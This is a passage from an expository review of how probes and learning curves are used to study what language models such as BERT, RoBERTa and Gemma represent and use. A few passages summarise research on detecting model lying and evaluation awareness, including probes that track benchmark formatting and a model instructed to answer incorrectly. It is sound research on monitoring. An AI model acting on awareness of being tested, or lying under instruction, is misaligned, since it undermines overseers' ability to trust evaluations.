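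The model with random labels is a better test because its pretraining exercise contained nothing to learn. It still beat the untrained BERT on eight of the nine tasks, although this comparison is rough because the results come from two studies. Training can evidently change vectors in ways that help a probe even when the model hasn't learned the pretraining exercise, so models with different pretraining exercises are a useful extra control. Alajrami and Aletras used only the full training sets, and the models might differ more with a few hundred examples.

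### Random networks and word associations

Some rules are simple enough to learn from scratch, as in the parity example. The usual check is to repeat the experiment on an untrained network of the same design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal version. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The researcher trains the same probe on B networks with random weights and calculates

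p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The probes used only 1,000 sentences, so this is weak evidence that BERT lacks information about sentiment, but it does show that beating chance is too low a standard. On parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

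The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. For predicting the coordinates of places, the baseline in the same study kept the pretrained word vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to 0.38. The trained final layers did significantly better than the random ones. Like the ELMo comparison, this one measures only what the upper layers add.

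Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested a similar claim on larger models. Fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in a place's name, predicted its coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2 models. Barenholtz examined two language models' lead over the fixed vectors and found that it came mostly from assigning places to the right country, not from locating them within it. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles matched a 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model.

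These fixed vectors also come from large amounts of text. They cast doubt on whether a language model has something like a map, but not on whether useful information was there before the probe was trained. A completely untrained network is a better control for testing whether that information was already there.

### Shortcuts in newer probes

Recent work on large models has found problems similar to that of the numerical reasoning set, which three rules could mostly solve without using the numbers. Some researchers have tried to use linear probes to detect *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that these probes mostly responded to the typical layout of benchmark questions and failed to generalise when the experimenters varied the layout separately from the context.

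Probes for lying have a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that nearly all the earlier probes scored below chance on a test that separated truth from compliance. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes for true and false statements often classified statements that were neither with high confidence. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that rated language learners' writing beat a baseline by 0.141 on familiar collections of texts but by only 0.043 on new ones (on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper attributes the drop to cues such as topic and language.

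All these probes might have had steep learning curves, since a layout or a topic is easy to pick up. More training examples from the same source would not have revealed the problem. Researchers can look for shortcuts by testing a probe on data where the suspected cue no longer matches the label, or by training partial-input classifiers like the answer-only RoBERTa. Both methods depend on someone having thought of the cue, so a probe that passes may still be using another one.

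### Slow learning despite prior knowledge

Unfamiliar wording can hide what a model knows. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families represent statements as true or false. They added typos, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested the probes on the altered text, so a mismatch between training and test wording cannot explain the results.

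For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements, but their performance fell as the text became less like the model's pretraining data. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. However, the probes also got worse on questions that the model had answered correctly in their normal form. The model evidently had those facts, or at least could produce the right answers, but the facts were harder to read from its vectors for the altered text. Some typos may also have destroyed information, such as by garbling a name.

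A learning curve for one wording is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks a fact. Testing several natural wordings helps, but researchers still have to decide whether recognising a fact in only some of them counts as knowledge.

Labels can also be too rare. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) fine-tuned BERT to find and classify names in news reports. They kept most of the training data but removed all but a few of the sentences containing one type of name, such as locations. BERT needed about 25 examples of the rare type before it began to predict it, and its performance levelled off at around 100. In biomedical text, it needed nearly 50 examples to begin predicting the rare type.

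BERT had presumably met thousands of place names in Wikipedia, so a lack of prior knowledge is an unlikely explanation for its failure on locations. The learner was part of the problem. Tänzer and colleagues replaced the usual classifier with one that averages the vectors of each class's examples and assigns a new word to the class with the nearest average:

c_k = (1 / |S_k|) Σ f(x_i), summed over the examples x_i in S_k

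Here S_k is the set of examples with label k, and f(x) is the vector that BERT and an added linear layer produce for x. This version did much better with few examples. It may do less well if one label covers several unrelated groups of words, because the average of those groups may not resemble any of them.

Learning curves usually show the total number of training examples on the horizontal axis, which hides how few examples a rare label has. If one item in 100 has a certain label, 1,000 random examples will include only about ten with that label. Researchers can draw subsets with the same number of examples per label and plot a separate curve for each label. But balanced subsets change how common each label is, so the results may not apply to a task where one label is rare.

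### Failed training runs

Under full fine-tuning, poor training settings may cause a slow curve. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained the larger BERT 50 times on RTE, a small NLI dataset, changing only the random seed. In 48% of the runs, accuracy stayed below 55%, close to guessing.

Much of the trouble came from one missing line in BERT's training algorithm. The standard algorithm, Adam, keeps running averages that start at zero, and corrects for this by multiplying the size of step t by

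√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

BERT's version left out the correction. By this formula, its tenth step was about 6.5 times too large and its thousandth about 1.3 times too large. Training on a small dataset usually takes few steps, so the error most distorts the left end of the learning curve, which researchers use as evidence of prior knowledge.

Training length also mattered. With 1,000 MultiNLI examples, BERT averaged 52.2% after three passes through the data and 67.5% after longer training. Resetting its top layers to random weights raised the three-pass result to 66.4%. So BERT learned the task faster after losing part of what it had learned in pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between fast learning and prior knowledge.

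Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, found that in failed runs the training signal almost vanished before it reached the lower layers. They recommend the corrected algorithm, a small learning rate and 20 passes through the data. These are their results over 25 seeds, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Task | Usual settings | Recommended settings |
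|---|---|---|
| RTE, accuracy | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| Recognising paraphrases, F1 | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA, correlation | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On RTE, the average score with the usual settings was below the 53% a model would get by always giving the more common answer. When the researchers cut other datasets to 1,000 examples, many more runs failed. Training on those 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset almost completely restored the original stability, so the failures had come mainly from too few steps rather than too few examples.

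Training for more steps creates a different problem, because it gives the model more opportunity to learn something new. The experiments on swapped words showed that long fine-tuning moves BERT's vectors further from where pretraining left them. But a short run may fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Plotting results for several training lengths at least shows how much they depend on training length.

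Runs still vary somewhat even with good settings. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs with almost the same training loss could differ noticeably in accuracy on new data. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) points out that runs with identical accuracy can still differ in their individual predictions and internal representations. The spread of scores therefore understates how much the seed affects the model.

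Freezing the model avoids most of these training problems, but a simple probe may miss information that a more flexible one could extract. A flexible probe can also learn more of the task by itself, and many other remedies for slow learning have the same drawback. The untrained network must therefore be tested with the same improved learner as the pretrained one.

### How to design a defensible experiment

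For the question of which objects float, a careful experiment would go as follows:

1. **Fix the target before training.** A target loss of 0.5 bits, for example, stops the researcher from picking whichever point on the curve gives the most interesting result. It is also worth deciding which result would count as evidence, such as the pretrained model reaching the target within 100 examples and the untrained one not reaching it within 4,000.
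2. **Separate the test items from the training items.** No test object should appear in training, and giveaway words such as "wooden" should not carry over either.
3. **Measure zero-shot accuracy.** The pretrained head can fill in "floats" or "sinks" in several natural wordings.
4. **Use nested subsets.** Every subset should have the same share of each label. Repeating this with several random draws shows how much depends on which examples came first.
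5. **Tune at every size.** The best learning rate, number of steps and probe size for 60 examples may be wrong for 4,000. Labels used for tuning belong in the total.
6. **Run several seeds and plot them all.** Zhang and colleagues recommend five or ten. They warn that choosing the best of many runs can overfit the validation data. An average can also mislead when half the runs have failed, so failed runs need a separate count.
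7. **Repeat everything on an untrained network.** It should have the same architecture, the same data and an equally thorough search for good settings. Keeping the pretrained word vectors and randomising the rest is a useful second control.
8. **Train on partial inputs.** One classifier can see only the object's name and another only the rest of the sentence. If the second does well, the sentences give the answer away. The first may do well for a legitimate reason, because its word vectors may already contain information about materials.

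The experiment also needs enough data to tell two curves apart. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes running a small pilot study and using the difference it finds to calculate how much data to collect. The formula for this lacks a sound theoretical basis, because it greatly undercounts the possible probes. There are 2^(32 × (D + 1)) possible probes with D + 1 weights of 32 bits each, but the formula uses 2³² × (D + 1). The recommended dataset sizes still gave at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the paper's case studies.

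Meeting these requirements with eight training sizes, ten seeds, five settings and two networks takes 800 runs for a single task and format. Le Scao and Rush's comparison took 1,892 fine-tuning runs and about 1,800 hours on a graphics processor. Probing a frozen model takes much less computation, because researchers can compute its vectors once and reuse them for every run.

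## Does the model use what the curve shows to be accessible?

A probe is a separate learner, so it may find information in a model's vectors that the model does not use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from an example. After training on MultiNLI, BERT tends to predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy.

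It is easy to see how this can happen in an invented model whose vectors have only two numbers. The first number is 3 if the object in the sentence floats and −3 if it sinks. The head multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 1. A probe could learn to detect floating objects from a couple of examples, and its learning curve would be almost vertical, but the first number would never affect the model's answer. More generally, if a linear head has weights w, moving a vector h by an amount c in the direction v changes the score by

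w·(h + cv) − w·h = c (w·v)

The effect on the output is zero whenever w·v = 0, however clearly v marks the property. To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to change the information about it inside the model and check whether the output changes as expected. An unrelated change of similar size should have less effect.

### Why networks carry unused information

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on versions of MultiNLI in which a chosen property could not help with the task. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense. They then used a probe to distinguish past from present tense in the network's vectors for new sentences. The probe scored 82.8% on this network and 82.9% on one trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

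Most of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. An automatic parser had sorted the sentences by tense, and its labels matched the probe's only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got into the training data.

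Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem with an artificial task. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and half the strings had a "c" inserted at a random place. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it with accuracy well above chance. When they made the network's vectors smaller, the probe's accuracy fell while the network's accuracy on the task stayed about the same. A network with spare capacity can evidently preserve details of its input that its task doesn't require.

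### Removing a property

Amnesic probing, the method that Elazar and colleagues used to erase phrase boundaries from BERT's vectors, tests for use directly. It trains a linear classifier to detect a property and then removes the direction that the classifier reads. For a direction u of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (u·h) u

The procedure repeats these steps until no linear classifier does noticeably better than always giving the most common label. BERT then predicts words from what remains. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. These are the results for the final layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict, a task on which it normally scores 94%:

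| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
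| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much the removal hurt performance. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero, though six properties are too few to estimate it precisely.

BERT may, however, make slight use of phrase boundaries in its final layer. When the word to predict was hidden, as it usually is in pretraining, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Removing random directions lowered it less, to 57.5% and 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information.

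The top row has a more serious problem. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the vector, and random removal did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, random removal did more damage than targeted removal, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used those two properties.

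They then tried two more precise methods, which remove only one direction per label. Mean projection finds the directions from the average vector of each class, while LEACE provably removes everything that a linear classifier could use:

| Word prediction after removing | Original method, replicated | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 8.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
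| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

Removing the same number of random directions now left accuracy at 93.7% or higher. BERT therefore seems to use these properties, but far less than the original figures suggested. The estimated accuracy loss from removing grammatical links drops from 87 points to between 7 and 15. These methods target only linearly readable information, so they may also underestimate a property's importance if the rest of the model can use it in another form.

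### When the training data fit two rules

A pretrained model's vectors usually contain several properties that could explain the labels in a new task. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied which of these properties a model adopts during full fine-tuning. In one task, the label is 1 if the main verb ends in "-ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring". But in the training data, every sentence with that label also contains the word "the", and no other sentence does, so a model can reach perfect training accuracy using either the verb ending or the word "the".

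The two rules give opposite answers on the test sentences, because those with an "-ing" main verb lack "the" and the others contain it. The *linguistic bias score* is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels on these sentences. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it shows no preference. The experiments paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length and capitalisation, to make 20 tasks.

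Warstadt and colleagues then inoculated the models by replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. With 10,000 training sentences, that is 10, 30 or 100 examples. They tested the RoBERTa models with varied amounts of pretraining text:

| Pretraining text | Where the grammatical rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | The models never fully switch, even at 1% |
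| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | Partly switched at 0% |

Without inoculation, only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the grammatical rule, and even it often followed the surface rule. Among the surface cues, most models ignored sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation. When capitalisation competed with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 contrary examples to adopt the grammatical rule reliably, and the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

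In control tasks where only one feature predicted the label, most models did almost perfectly on sentences from new templates, so their failures did not come from an inability to learn the grammatical features. The exceptions were models pretrained on less than 100 million words, which did poorly on two grammatical features. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent grammatical features early but need far more text to learn to prefer them.

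However, the control tasks measured accuracy only after fine-tuning on a full training set. A model that needs 50 examples to learn a feature and one that needs 5,000 could both pass. The gap between representing a feature and preferring it may therefore be partly due to learning speed, if the model settles on the surface rule before it has learned the grammatical one. Separate learning curves for each feature would help test this explanation.

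### Predicting the choice from description length

Lovering and colleagues made that kind of comparison. They measured how easily a model learns each feature by its online codelength, the area under the loss curve, which they call minimum description length (MDL). Then they compared the two features:

relative extractability = MDL(s) / MDL(t)

Here t is the target feature, which always gives the right label, and s is a spurious feature that usually accompanies it. A ratio above 1 means that t is easier to learn than s. They hypothesized that the higher the ratio, the fewer counterexamples (examples with s but not t) a model would need before it relied on t.

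They first trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the spurious feature. When the target feature was the presence of a 1, the ratio was slightly above 1, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target feature was a match between the first and last numbers, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network still relied on the 2 when counterexamples made up a large share of the data. The matching rule's codelength was 398 kilobits, although sending its 200,000 yes-or-no labels without a classifier would take only 200 kilobits, because the classifiers trained on the small early blocks overfitted and predicted later labels worse than chance.

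The main experiments asked models to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. In one task, the target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. There were 20 such pairs of features, and counterexamples made up between 0% and 50% of the training data. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the lowest share of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model's F1 score exceeded 0.99. These are the rank correlations between that share and three measures of extractability:

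| Model | Ratio of the two codelengths | Codelength of the spurious feature alone | Codelength of the target alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

The negative values in the first column mean that models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was relatively easy to learn. When the ratio was high enough, models adopted the target without any counterexamples. A measure based on learning curves thus predicted which feature a model would rely on after fine-tuning, which is the strongest reply to the objection that accessibility is unrelated to behaviour.

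The last column shows that the target's own codelength predicted little for RoBERTa and nothing for GPT-2. A steep learning curve for a property is therefore weak evidence that a fine-tuned model will use it, unless competing properties have slower curves.

These results also don't show that a probe on a *frozen* model would predict as well, because Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change when they measured codelength. They therefore predicted the outcome of one kind of fine-tuning from another. For the English tasks, they also measured the target's codelength by training models to tell counterexamples from sentences with both features, which is the same distinction the fine-tuned model has to learn. On the number sequences, a more direct measurement ranked the target rules in the same order. Lovering and colleagues say they have not established a causal link, and suggest testing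 for one by changing a feature's extractability with extra training before the main task. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the idea to fine-tuning with rewards and found a similar bias.

### Swapping representations after inoculation

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, combined inoculation with a test of whether the model uses the information. The sentences in each of their 2,678 pairs differ by one word. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but adding "not" to both sentences reverses the entailment. A BERT model trained on SNLI got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2% of the negated ones. It could hardly have been so consistently wrong by chance,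 so it must have been using the relation between the two words while ignoring the "not".

After lossless inoculation, BERT scored 90.0% on negated pairs, and its accuracy on SNLI barely moved, from 90.8% to 90.5%. The test pairs substituted different words from the training pairs, so BERT could not have memorised the answers. A BERT with random weights reached only 62.3%. This is good evidence that pretraining contributed a great deal, but accuracy alone does not reveal how the inoculated model arrives at its answers. Geiger and colleagues wanted to know whether it had learned this rule:

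answer = the relation between the two words, reversed if "not" is present

The researchers first used probes to look for the word relation at 36 places in the network, three positions in each of 12 layers. The probes detected it at 34 of them, so the results gave little indication of where, or whether, the model used it.

Geiger and colleagues then swapped vectors between inputs. They ran BERT on one sentence pair, replaced one vector with the vector from the same place for another pair, and ran the rest of the network. If that vector encodes the word relation and BERT follows the rule, the answer should flip when the two pairs have opposite relations and stay the same otherwise. They tested every combination of pairs at one promising place, the third-layer vector of the changed word in the second sentence, which took about 7 million swaps.

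Geiger and colleagues found four separate groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 sentence pairs in which every swap had the predicted result. Together these make up 9% of the dataset. If each swap had changed the answer at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸. That baseline is easy to beat, because similar words have similar vectors and their swaps are not independent. The largest group covers only 13 of the 69 narrower terms in the dataset. They conclude that BERT *partially* implements the rule, and note that other locations might account for more of the data.

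The learning curve shows that inoculation quickly changed BERT's behaviour. The swaps show that, for some inputs, BERT's answers depend on a vector that carries the word relation in the way the rule requires. Geiger and colleagues examined only the inoculated model, so the swaps don't show when this dependence arose. Repeating them before inoculation could show whether the same vector already controlled the answers.

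### Causal tests on larger models

Similar gaps between reading and use appear in newer models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had instructions to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A linear probe could separate true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. To see which parts of the probe's direction affected the answers, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates each vector as a sum of a few out of 16,384 learned directions, called features. They then removed different parts of the vectors at layer 20:

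| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that ranked high both in alignment with the probe and in estimated effect on the answer | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The probe's direction influences the model, but the features closest to that direction account for only about a third of the effect. Removing those features took away more than twice as much of the vector's length as removing the more effective set, so the size of the change does not explain their weaker effect. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by both activation strength and alignment, 17.6% of the answers changed. A probe can therefore help find what a model uses, but its weights alone are a poor guide.

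Removing the more effective set also didn't make the model more truthful. Of 90 changed answers, 86 went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whatever the correct answer is. The study covers one model and one layer, and the answers that stayed the same may have relied on copies of the information elsewhere in the network.

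A probe can also predict what a model will write even if the vectors it reads don't cause that output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe could predict the animal from Llama-3-8B's vectors at the end of the prompt, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the vectors at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases. It could still use the earlier words of the prompt, so it may have chosen the animal from those.

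*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar result for models that write out their reasoning. Swapping internal states changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The paper presents this result as exploratory.

Hanna and Ameisen also found a case where a model does use information about a later word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". In Qwen3-14B, features that stand for "accountant" are already active by then. Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" correctly, while setting random features to zero had much less effect.

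The versions with 4 and 8 billion weights often failed to choose "an", and they had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Multiplying the activity of these features by five made the correct "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random features did not help. The smaller models therefore already had a working connection from the later word to the article, but it was often too weak to determine their choice.
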